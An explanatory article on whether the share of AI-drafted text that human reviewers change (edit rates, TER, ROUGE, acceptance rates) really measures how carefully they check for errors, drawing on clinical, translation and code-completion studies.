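# Using human edit rates on AI drafts as a measure of oversight quality

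## What is an edit rate, and how is it calculated?

An edit rate is the share of an AI-written draft that a person changes before sending, filing or merging it. Nurses and doctors now use AI drafts to answer patients, translators correct machine output, programmers accept or reject suggested code, and police officers finish reports that software started. In each case, the AI output is the draft and the person who checks it is the reviewer. A computer can compare the draft with the finished version at almost no cost, so an organisation that promises human review can easily use the edit rate as apparent proof that the review took place.

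The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein published the basic measure, edit distance, in 1965, and translation researchers were counting corrections to machine output decades ago. Medical researchers have taken up the practice quickly. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, counted 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and reported that researchers commonly used edit distance and message length to describe what happened to the drafts.

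### One edited reply

In 2024 a Dutch university hospital let its physicians start their replies to patients from a draft by GPT-4. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) includes one draft alongside the reply the physician sent. The patient had had a norovirus infection and was going to send in a stool sample. The draft, 38 words long in English translation, confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised sending the sample after that. The physician's reply, about 80 words long, opened with sympathy for the stomach flu, told the patient to wait four weeks, named the test (calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation), mentioned possible cultures if the value was high, and closed with good wishes.

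That is a heavy edit by any standard, but we can't tell from the two texts alone why the physician made it. Perhaps the physician read the draft closely, decided that three weeks was too short for this test, and fixed it. Perhaps the draft, which doesn't mention calprotectin, was so bad that anybody answering this patient would have rewritten most of it, careful or not. Or the physician may like to begin with sympathy and end with "get well soon". All three explanations could be true at once.

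Taste plays some part in what physicians edit. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of physicians about a similar tool. Some disliked the "overly nice" tone of the drafts, while one said the empathic tone made sending the message feel better. One physician could therefore keep an opening line that another would delete, even if both read the medical content equally carefully. A preference edit is a change of style, tone or wording that corrects no error.

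Organisations want scrutiny from review, which means checking a draft closely enough that the reviewer would probably catch a consequential error, one that would matter if the draft went out uncorrected. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Workload is the time and effort spent reviewing and repairing drafts, whether or not the reviewer catches anything. A poor draft can raise both the edit rate and the workload without changing the level of scrutiny.

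The quantity closest to the purpose of review is the catch rate:

catch rate = consequential errors that reviewers notice and correct ÷ consequential errors in the drafts

A measure of oversight should rise and fall with the chance of catching a consequential error. Calculating a catch rate is difficult in practice because somebody must already know which errors the drafts contained. An edit rate is appealing mostly because it requires only the AI draft and the edited version.

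### Counting the changes

Most edit rates start from Levenshtein distance, which NIST's *Levenshtein distance* (2019) defines as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The units can be characters or whole words. A program finds the number by filling in a grid. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i units of the draft and the first j units of the final text. Then

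D(i, j) = the smallest of: D(i−1, j) + 1; D(i, j−1) + 1; D(i−1, j−1) + c

where c is 0 if the two units at that point match and 1 if they differ. The three options stand for deleting a unit, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. The edges of the grid are easy (turning i units into nothing takes i deletions), and the bottom corner holds the answer. Note that this is the shortest route between two texts. It need not be the route that the reviewer took: a doctor who deletes a paragraph, thinks again and restores it has a distance of zero.

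A raw count favours short documents, so analysts divide by some length, which can change the result. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) asked ten resident physicians to improve summaries of 100 hospital stays. For each stay, the residents edited one summary by an AI system and one by the patient's own doctors, with three minutes for each. The AI summaries took 617 character edits on average and the doctors' summaries 782, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Small and colleagues divided each summary's edit count by the length of its longer version, before or after editing, the rates were 31.5% for the AI and 44.8% for the doctors, and the difference was highly significant.

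The same team also tried to measure how much the edits changed the meaning. They used a language model trained on clinical notes to turn each version into a list of numbers representing its content, then used the distance between the lists to calculate a "semantic change" of 2.4% for the AI summaries. The residents changed nearly a third of the text but, by this measure, hardly any of the meaning. They may have been mostly polishing, but correcting a single dose would probably also barely change the score, because it covers the meaning of the whole document.

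Translation researchers wanted a measure that penalizes reordering less. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines translation edit rate (TER) as the number of edits needed to make a machine translation match a reference translation, divided by the average length of the references in words. The edits are insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts, which move a run of words to another place. A shift counts as one edit however many words move and however far, a choice that Snover and colleagues admit is "somewhat arbitrary".

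An example from the paper shows the weakness of comparing with a fixed reference. The machine translation had "this week the Saudis denied" where the reference had "Saudi Arabia denied this week", and it left out the word "American" before the name of a newspaper. Matching the reference takes one shift, two substitutions and one insertion. Four edits against a 13-word reference give an edit rate of 31%, though the two sentences mean nearly the same thing.

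The remedy was human-targeted translation edit rate, HTER. A person corrects the machine's sentence until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and the program then counts edits against that corrected version. In its everyday form, where the correction is the only reference, the formula is

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the corrected text

Snover and colleagues divided by the average length of the original references rather than the length of the corrected text, because they worried that "crafty annotators" would favour long corrections to lower the score.

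With targeted corrections, the average edit rate on their test sentences fell from 49.6% to 33.5%, presumably because many of the apparent errors were acceptable wordings that the references did not use. But the fall depended on unusual working conditions. Snover and colleagues coached the annotators to make as few edits as possible, taught them which changes the formula counts, and let them spend 3 to 7 minutes on a sentence. They warn that annotators with no incentive to keep edits down produce much higher scores, which no longer correspond to the minimum repair. HTER was designed to grade a machine and to exclude edits made only from preference. A nurse working through an inbox has had no such coaching, so the same formula applied to her edits reflects both the faults of the draft and her own habits.

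In that experiment, other annotators then checked the corrected sentences without seeing the machine's output, and changed another 0.63 words per sentence, mostly to fix small slips such as verb tense. The first group had been coached and had minutes to spend on each sentence, but they still missed some errors and "typically erred in favor of the system output".

Vendors have formulas of their own. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied an AI scribe, a program that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. The vendor supplied a figure for the percentage of each note that the physician retained:

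percentage retained = 1 − (word-level edits ÷ words in the final note)

Word-level edits are additions, substitutions and deletions. Taylor and colleagues converted the vendor's figure into a percentage of words changed. In their pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians also rated errors in the drafts. The name of the vendor's measure is a little misleading, because the formula divides the number of edits by the number of words in the final text and subtracts the result from 1. If a physician keeps all 100 words of a draft and adds 100 words about the physical examination, the formula gives 1 − 100/200, or 50% "retained", although every word of the draft is still there. If another physician cuts a rambling 200-word draft to 80 words, the formula gives 1 − 120/80, or −50%, unless the vendor stops the scale at zero.

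### Counting the words in common

Some researchers use ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1, scores from computational linguistics that measure how many words the two texts share, regardless of order. ROUGE-1, in its usual recall form, divides the number of shared words by the length of the reference text. BLEU-1 divides it by the length of the text under test and applies a penalty if that text is shorter than the reference.

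For the norovirus reply, such scores count the 17 of the draft's 38 words that recur somewhere in the physician's version. That is 45% of the draft, or 21% of the physician's 80 words. But most of the 17 are words like "the", "to" and "is", and almost none of the draft's phrases remain.

BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 can give very different results for the same replies. In the Dutch trial, physicians began 529 replies from the draft. For 302 of those, BLEU-1 was below 0.1, with a median of 0.01, which suggests that the physicians discarded nearly all of the draft. The median ROUGE-1 for the same 302 replies was 0.58, which suggests that they kept more than half. The drafts had a median of 50 words and the sent replies 37, so dividing by the length of one rather than the other cannot easily explain so large a gap. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues relied on BLEU-1 and treated the 302 drafts as discarded,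 reasoning that some physicians had clicked on the draft when they meant to start from a blank page. Anyone comparing two hospitals on "ROUGE" or "BLEU" should ask for the code used to calculate the score as well as its name.

They also report a percentage of "words adjusted", which is the difference in word count between draft and reply, divided by the draft's word count. This isn't an edit rate, because a physician who replaced all 50 words of a draft with 50 others would score zero. Replies that physicians wrote from a blank page after declining the draft scored 46%, slightly below the 51% for drafts that physicians opened and then cut heavily.

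### Counting acceptances

For program code, and for any tool with an "insert" button, the usual measure is the acceptance rate, which is the share of suggestions shown that the user accepts. It is the crudest of the measures because it doesn't include edits the user makes after accepting.

The closest equivalent in patient messaging is how often clinicians click "start with draft". Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, divided each clinician's clicks by the number of replies for which a draft was available, and found a mean of 20% among 162 clinicians at Stanford. Pooling all those replies, which gives busy clinicians more weight, lowers the figure to about 14%, and including replies for which no draft existed lowers it to about 11%. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative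 Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, divided by all drafts generated and got 12% for clinics in Colorado. Stanford's 20% and Colorado's 12% should not be compared directly because they were calculated differently. The Dutch figure was 58% of replies, but it drops to 25% without the 302 drafts that physicians opened and then mostly discarded.

Red Hat and IBM ran into this problem with Ansible Lightspeed, a tool that suggests code in Ansible, a language for automating computer systems. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, followed 3,910 returning users through 62,099 suggestions. The users accepted 40,938 of them, an acceptance rate of 65.9%. They then deleted 7,436 of the accepted suggestions, rewrote half or more of another 2,713, and in 306 others made lighter edits but changed the module name, the term that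 tells Ansible which action to carry out. Sahoo and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter figure:

strong acceptance rate = suggestions accepted, not deleted, less than 50% edited and with critical parts unchanged ÷ suggestions shown

Counting only strong acceptances lowers the rate from 65.9% to 49.1%. Strong acceptance is a better guide to whether the code was useful, but it is no better than the ordinary rate at showing whether anyone checked the code. A suggestion that the user never read and one that the user tested line by line both count as accepted if the text stays in place. The 50% threshold is also generous, because a suggestion with 49% of its text rewritten counts the same as an untouched one.

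The edit rate measures how much of a draft changed, while the edited share is the share of drafts that the reviewer changed at all. The remaining drafts make up the unedited share. An average edit rate of 10% across ten drafts could mean that the reviewer lightly corrected every draft, or that they left nine unchanged and completely replaced the tenth.

### The same reply under four formulas

Take an invented draft of exactly 40 words, from a clinic to a patient whose treatment plan calls for 10 mg of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug:

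> Hello Maria, thank you so much for reaching out to us today. Your blood pressure readings are still high. Please increase your lisinopril to 20 mg once daily, keep measuring at home, and send us your readings in two weeks.

Suppose a 40-word AI draft gives a dose as "20" when it should be "10". A reviewer who corrects the mistake changes one word in 40, for an edit rate of 2.5%. Measured in characters, the edit rate is one in 222, or less than half a percent.

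Another reviewer doesn't check the dose but finds the opening gushy and replaces the first sentence with "Dear Ms Lopez, I was glad that we could talk on Monday." That changes 12 words, or 30%, but the patient still gets the wrong dose. If the clinic ranks its staff by edit rate, the second reviewer looks twelve times as thorough as the first.

A third reviewer moves the sentence about the readings to the end of the message and changes nothing else. Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving text, so the sentence's seven words count as seven deletions and seven insertions, for 14 edits, or 35%. TER counts the move as a single shift, or 2.5%, the same as correcting the dose. The ROUGE-1 score doesn't change, because all the words are still there.

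| Change to the draft | Levenshtein distance, in words | TER | ROUGE-1 overlap | Vendor's "percentage retained" | Dose sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Wrong |
| "20" becomes "10" | 2.5% | 2.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | Right |
| New greeting | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% | Wrong |
| One sentence moved to the end | 35% | 2.5% | 100% | 65% | Wrong |

(The table ignores punctuation, which TER proper counts as words.)

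The example is artificial, but small corrections that matter also occur in practice. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates medication edits with a draft that had a patient taking "one pump" of Keppra, an epilepsy drug. The corrected note changed those two words to 500 mg.

Every row of the table would also pass the 50% test for strong acceptance. The rule about critical parts could help if the clinic listed doses as critical, as Lightspeed does with module names. Correcting "20" to "10" would then turn an accepted draft into a rejected one. But the draft with the uncorrected wrong dose would still count as a success.

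### What the software must record

The formulas require both the AI draft and the final edited version for every item. Some of these texts are often missing, and different kinds of gaps bias the edit rate in different directions.

The log must include the original draft exactly as the reviewer saw it. Some laws on AI-written police reports now require agencies to keep this first version. If a system overwrites the draft as the reviewer types, there is nothing to compare the final version with. A less obvious mistake is to log the model's raw output when software changes it before the reviewer sees it. Lightspeed, for example, applies rules that replace outdated syntax and remove passwords. Comparing the raw output with the final code would count those changes as the programmers' edits and make the edit rate too high.

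The calculation also needs the final text, captured at the right moment. If the software takes its snapshot when the user clicks "accept", it misses all later repairs, and the rate is too low. Lightspeed's users deleted 18% of the suggestions they had accepted, and a snapshot taken at the click would have missed those deletions. If the snapshot comes too late, a colleague's additions count as the reviewer's edits, and the rate is too high.

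Discarded drafts are the gap that matters most for oversight, because throwing out a bad draft and starting again may be the most useful thing a reviewer does. If the organisation calculates edit rates only from drafts that people used, the worst drafts drop out, the average falls, and the reviewer who rejected them gets no credit. Counting each discarded draft as 100% edited gives reviewers too much credit, because people also discard good drafts out of habit or by mistake. The log should record refusals as a separate category, with a reason if possible. Lightspeed did not record why users deleted suggestions they had accepted, so Sahoo and colleagues could only guess that some found the greyed-out preview hard to read and accepted a suggestion to inspect it, while others were trying out different prompts.

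Reviewers can also use only part of a draft. The scribe tools in Guo, Hu and colleagues' study of clinicians' edits draft a note in sections, and the clinician chooses which to insert. If the software compares only the inserted sections, the edit rate leaves out a clinician's decision to omit a faulty assessment. But comparing the whole draft with the whole note counts a section the clinician never wanted as a large deletion.

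Edits are even harder to measure when the text leaves the program. According to *For the record*, a review of voice-based documentation tools, most of the products in one comparison required users to copy and paste the text into the patient's record. If a doctor pastes a draft into the record and corrects it there, the scribe's own log doesn't record the corrections, so the edit rate is too low. If the tool also treats unsaved drafts as rejected, the acceptance rate is too low as well. When the draft is compared with the finished record instead, laboratory results that the doctor pasted in from elsewhere count as additions to the draft, which raises the edit rate.

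The log should also include timestamps, though they are better evidence of workload than of scrutiny. Garcia and colleagues measured reading time from the last opening of a message to the click to reply, and writing time from that click to sending. A message left open during a phone call therefore counts as being read. To limit such errors, they excluded intervals above 3,000 seconds, while the Dutch team set limits of ten minutes for reading and six for writing. Heavier editing was associated with more work in the Dutch data, where physicians who discarded most of a draft spent a median of 100 seconds writing, compared with 74 for those who kept more of it.

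Finally, the records have to be complete, or any gaps at least have to be random. Physicians in the Davis pilot made 7,545 notes with the scribe, but because of technical problems Taylor and colleagues could get the vendor's per-note figure for only 960 of them, about one in eight. Family practice and internal medicine supplied 97% of those 960 notes and dermatology supplied none, so a "typical" edit rate from that log mainly describes two specialties.

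## What can an edit rate show about scrutiny in principle?

Even if a clinic has repaired its logs and knows exactly which drafts its staff changed, it still has to infer the catch rate from those edits. A small mathematical model shows why that is hard.

Let p be the share of drafts that contain a consequential error, d the reviewer's catch rate, and s the chance that the reviewer makes a preference edit to a draft. For simplicity, assume that a faulty draft contains only one error, that reviewers never make correct text wrong, and that finding an error doesn't change their chance of making a preference edit.

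The reviewer then corrects an error in a share pd of all drafts. A draft goes out unchanged only if the reviewer neither corrects an error nor makes a preference edit, which happens in a share (1 − s)(1 − pd) of cases. The edited share, E, is everything else:

E = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − pd)

The share of drafts that are sent with an error still in them is p(1 − d). The clinic can read E from its log, but one equation isn't enough to determine three unknowns.

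### Two reviewers with the same edited share

In this example, one draft in ten contains an error (p = 0.10). Anna catches 90% of the errors and edits 5% of drafts for style (s = 0.05). Her edited share is 1 − 0.95 × 0.91, or about 13.6%. Ben catches only 10% of the errors but edits 12.7% of drafts for style (s = 0.127). His edited share is 1 − 0.873 × 0.99, which is also about 13.6%. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 contain an error. Anna sends out 10 of these uncorrected, and Ben sends out 90.

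Measuring the amount of text changed makes the comparison worse. In the blood pressure message, correcting the dose changed 2.5% of the words and rewriting the greeting changed 30%. If those changes were typical in size, Anna's average edit rate would be 0.09 × 2.5% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 1.7%. Ben's would be 3.8%, more than twice as high.

If the clinic knew s, it could find the catch rate by rearranging the formula to get pd = 1 − (1 − E)/(1 − s) and dividing by p. But the result is very sensitive to s. With E at 13.6% and p at 10%, setting s to 5% gives a catch rate of about 90%, while setting it to 12.7% gives about 10%. Few organisations know to within eight percentage points how often their staff change greetings. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a reviewer who is already typing a new dose may be more likely to change the greeting too.

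### Why an edited share might fall

Organisations often watch the trend rather than the level. Suppose the edited share falls from 20.2% to 8.8% over a year, while s stays at 0.05. At least three histories fit:

| | Drafts with an error (p) | Catch rate (d) | Edited share (E) | Errors sent per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 80% | 20.2% | 40 |
| The AI improved | 5% | 80% | 8.8% | 10 |
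| The reviewer grew complacent | 20% | 20% | 8.8% | 160 |
| Both happened | 10% | 40% | 8.8% | 60 |

A manager could present the same chart as proof that the AI is getting better or that nobody is reading the drafts any more, even though the number of errors sent differs by a factor of 16 between the two cases.

In the bottom row, the AI makes half as many errors as before, but more of them reach patients. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It models a recruiter who can either make the effort to judge a candidate correctly or follow an AI's signal. The recruiter makes the effort only when the signal leaves enough doubt. If a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1, the recruiter checks only candidates whose chance of being good, given the signal, is between 10% and 90%. A more precise AI puts more candidates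 outside that range, so the recruiter checks fewer of them. In the model, joint accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter always checks, or when the AI is perfect, because checking is unnecessary, and it is lower in between.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each, and randomly varied whether they had AI help and how good it was. The recruiters knew which kind of AI they had. Those with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, followed its recommendations more automatically and judged the candidates less accurately than those with the worse AI. Selecting candidates isn't the same as correcting drafts, and other upgrades may not reduce accuracy as much. But the experiment shows that improving an AI can make its reviewers less careful, so both changes may contribute to a falling edit rate.

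A drop in preference edits could also explain part of a fall, since newer drafts may sound more like the people who send them. It can't explain the whole fall in the example, because the edited share would still be 16% if s dropped to zero and nothing else changed. A change in the mix of work can also lower the edit rate. If the clinic starts sending its most complicated messages straight to a doctor, p may fall among the remaining drafts without any change in the AI or the staff.

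Even the catch rate, d, can change while the reviewer stays the same, because it is an average over different kinds of error. If a reviewer catches 90% of wrong names and 30% of wrong doses, and the two errors are equally common, d is 60%. If an update to the AI then eliminates the wrong names, d drops to 30%.

Experts treat different errors differently. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. The researchers randomly labelled the score as a colleague's or an AI grader's. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the fair mark under the AI label than under the colleague label, according to the regression estimate (the raw averages, 1.39 and 1.59 points, differ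 by less). When the score was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. A single catch rate for those teachers would not show that they deferred to the AI mainly when it was too harsh.

### What follows if the error rate is known

There is one firm inference. Every draft in which the reviewer corrects an error is an edited draft, so the corrected drafts can't outnumber the edited ones. That means pd ≤ E, and therefore

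d ≤ E/p

The inequality holds whether or not preference edits are independent of corrections. For example, it holds if the reviewer changes the greeting only after correcting a dose, or never does both in the same draft.

Suppose an audit finds errors in 20% of drafts and reviewers edit 8.8% of all drafts. Their catch rate is at most 0.088/0.20, or 44%, so they leave at least 56% of the drafts with errors unedited. A clinic with these rates can conclude that its review is not thorough, without examining the edits themselves.

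A high edited share, by contrast, is compatible with any catch rate, including zero, because all the edits could be preference edits.

The bound is uninformative whenever E is at least as large as p, because the upper limit it places on the catch rate is then 100% or higher (176%, for example, if E is 8.8% and p is 5%). This is the case for both Anna and Ben, who each edit 13.6% of drafts against an error rate of 10%. It will happen more often as the AI improves. If one draft in a hundred contains a consequential error, the bound is uninformative even for a reviewer who edits only one draft in fifty.

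The bound is tightest when all of the AI's output is wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them students in their final year, to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and in the last ten it was always wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, participants could be right in that last block only by overriding the AI. They were right 58% of the time, so they overrode 58% of the AI's answers and accepted the other 42%. The error rate p was 100% in this block, so the override rate equals the catch rate.

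An override rate of 58% looks like vigorous oversight to anyone who doesn't know what the AI was doing, but only 12.5% of the participants reported afterwards that they had noticed its reliability declining. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% did. Some participants classified each sound on their own before seeing the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy stayed roughly level, but they still abandoned some correct answers because of the AI.

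The audit used to estimate p must cover the same kind of drafts that the reviewers saw and count the same kind of errors, and the estimate must allow for chance. If auditors find errors in 20 of 200 drafts, the estimate of p is 10%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6.6% to 15%. If reviewers edited 5% of drafts, the catch rate is at most 50% when p is 10%, but could be as high as 76% when p is 6.6%. An organisation should use the low end of the range for p if it wants to accuse its reviewers of carelessness.

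When drafts can contain several errors, the bound applies to the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer corrects, and the share of individual errors corrected can exceed it. Suppose two drafts in ten are faulty, one with nine errors and the other with one. A reviewer who edits only the worse draft, and fixes everything in it, has corrected 90% of the errors, although E/p is 50%. The bound holds only if discarded drafts also count as edited.

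Planting known errors in the drafts is one way to estimate d itself rather than a ceiling on it.

### Skill and eagerness to edit

Suppose an expert checks every dose in a batch of drafts, so the clinic knows which doses were wrong and which the reviewers changed. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book, is a standard way to analyse such data. A hit is a wrong dose that the reviewer corrects, so the hit rate is the catch rate. A false alarm is a correct dose that the reviewer changes.

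The theory assumes that each dose gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Wrong doses make a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and it represents skill. The threshold is how strong the impression must be before the reviewer makes a change, and it represents eagerness to edit. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use the standard formulas to score people who check AI output:

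sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A threshold of zero is neutral, and a positive one means the reviewer is reluctant to make changes. The table shows four invented reviewers who check doses, 10% of which are wrong.

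| Reviewer | Wrong doses corrected | Correct doses changed | Sensitivity | Threshold | All doses changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 | 11.5% |
| Reluctant | 45% | 1% | 2.20 | 1.23 | 5.4% |
| Suspicious | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 | 52% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The careful and reluctant reviewers are about equally skilled, but the reluctant one wants more evidence before changing a dose. The suspicious reviewer catches as many errors as the careful one, but also changes half of the correct doses. The guesser, who can't tell a right dose from a wrong one, makes over four times as many changes as the careful reviewer.

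A suspicious reviewer can have a high catch rate as well as a high edit rate. Peh and colleagues point out that a test that counts only hits rewards suspicion, and they recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors to see whether reviewers leave them alone. They also correct for small numbers, because a reviewer who catches three errors out of three would otherwise have infinite sensitivity. The correction adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, which changes 3/3 to 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

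False alarms do damage when the reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants using it were right 81% of the time, so they must have overridden a correct answer in at least 9% of cases. Preference edits are not false alarms, so anyone applying the theory to an edit log must first separate them from attempted corrections.

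*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides figures from real experts. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with scores from an AI judge. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale, and told the experts only that the AI could be wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. These rates imply a sensitivity of 1.13 and a threshold of 0.72, so the experts had moderate skill and were reluctant to object. With the same skill and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also objected to about 29% of the correct scores.

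The experts could also revise their own earlier ratings, and they revised 21% of them when the AI's score was wrong and 17% when it was right. They were changing their own work rather than an AI draft, but the small difference shows that how often people revise can depend only weakly on whether there is an error to find.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to AI oversight in general. They argue that oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and that researchers should study what affects people's sensitivity to errors separately from what affects their tendency to report an error. They extend the idea to unfair outputs, where it is harder to apply because no one can count hits and misses without first choosing a standard of fairness.

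How an organisation should respond to a low catch rate depends on whether reviewers have a high threshold for editing or low sensitivity to errors. Telling people to be more critical may lower their threshold, but it won't help them recognise a wrong dose if they don't know the drug. Low sensitivity isn't always the reviewer's fault, either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates whether people can detect the relevant cues from whether those cues are available. A reviewer who can't open the patient's treatment plan can't tell whether the dose should be 10 mg or 20 mg, however carefully they read the draft.

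### Rare errors

The best threshold depends on how common errors are. In a slightly simplified form of the formula that Peh and colleagues give, a reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should change a dose when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong dose as from a right one, where

β = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a needless change ÷ cost of a missed error]

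If missing an error is nine times as bad as making a needless change, then when 10% of doses are wrong, β is 9 × 1/9 = 1, a neutral threshold. When 1% are wrong, β is 99 × 1/9 = 11. An ideal reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.17 would go from catching 86% of errors to 49%, and false alarms would fall from 14% to 1.4%. The number of errors sent per 1,000 doses would also fall, from 14 to 5. So part of the drop in catch rate that follows an improvement in the AI may be sensible if the reviewer weighs misses and needless changes correctly, but not if they treat a potentially fatal error like a typo.

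Real people also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage or tumours in scans. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared rare targets (present in 1–30% of trials) with common ones (40–60%). People needed much more evidence to report a target when targets were rare, and their threshold was 1.8 standard deviations higher. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not differ reliably. In individual studies, making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

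Reviewing mostly correct drafts has the same basic structure, since the reviewer only occasionally sees a wrong one. But the evidence comes from images, and even there it has several complications.

Early laboratory studies with radiologists gave mixed results. Researchers also disagreed about how far hasty keypresses explain missed rare targets. A 2007 study reported that people rarely miss these targets if they can take back a response, but a 2009 study found that they still frequently miss some types. Caruso and colleagues found larger effects in less precise studies, which can be a sign of publication bias, although they think differences in method are the more likely reason. More than half of the roughly 140 comparisons eligible for their analysis lacked the necessary data.

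Feedback is the complication that matters most for draft review. The shift in threshold was considerably larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. People who are repeatedly told they were right to report no target learn to expect none. Without feedback, some experiments on road hazards and blood cells found no clear shift towards missing rare targets, and in some classification tasks people instead began to count milder cases as targets. Reviewers of AI drafts seldom learn what they missed, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem for them. If reviewers start objecting to milder faults as serious ones become rare, the edit rate could hold steady even while the AI improves.

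People can also infer that errors are rare without any feedback on their answers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. The students got no feedback in the main part, but the experimenters told them the proportion of cancerous cells before each block. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes of seven students were slightly worse, because most of the voters were wrong in the same direction.

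The same team then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images that needed labels, but the researchers varied their share among the extra images that came with feedback. Raising that share from 20% to 50%, so that participants saw the cells more often, reduced misses and increased false alarms on the images without feedback.

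Other work casts some doubt on whether the threshold is the whole explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, reduced misses by mixing in trials with known targets, but the benefit depended on how often the probes contained the same target. A reviewer who gets better at spotting one kind of error may not get better at spotting others.

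### What random assignment adds

In most workplaces, reviewers don't see the same drafts. A senior nurse may get the complicated messages, where the AI makes more errors, and so edit a larger share of drafts than a colleague with the same catch rate. Randomly assigning drafts gives each reviewer the same p and the same mix of errors, apart from chance differences. One audit of the common pool can then be used to estimate p for every reviewer's bound.

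Chance can hide a large drop in scrutiny. Suppose 10% of drafts contain errors and a reviewer has a 5% chance of editing any draft for other reasons. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, their edited share falls only from 13.6% to 9.8%. With 200 drafts per reviewer, that drop is smaller than the margin of error on the 13.6% figure, which is nearly five percentage points either way.

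And randomisation does nothing about taste. Anna and Ben had the same p all along, and they would still tie at 13.6%.

It is more useful for explaining a fall over time. When the clinic adopts a new AI, it can keep generating some drafts with the old one (on closed cases, so that no patient gets a worse reply) and mix them in at random, without telling the reviewers which AI wrote each draft. Suppose the old AI still makes errors in 20% of its drafts. If the reviewers are as diligent as before, they should still edit about 20.2% of those drafts, even as the figure for the new AI drops to 8.8%. If their catch rate has fallen to 40%, they will edit only 12.6% of the old AI's drafts. A change in style edits alone can't explain that figure, because with p at 20% the bound limits their catch rate to 63%, well below the 80% they started with.

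## Do clinicians who edit AI drafts catch the errors in them?

To test whether clinicians who edit drafts also catch the errors in them, researchers need drafts whose errors they already know. Joshua Biro and colleagues ran such a test at MedStar Health, a hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area, and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to review and edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained significant errors.

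Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flawed drafts. One had a typo in a medication's name, and one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last was about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but the draft treated the illness as a stomach bug.

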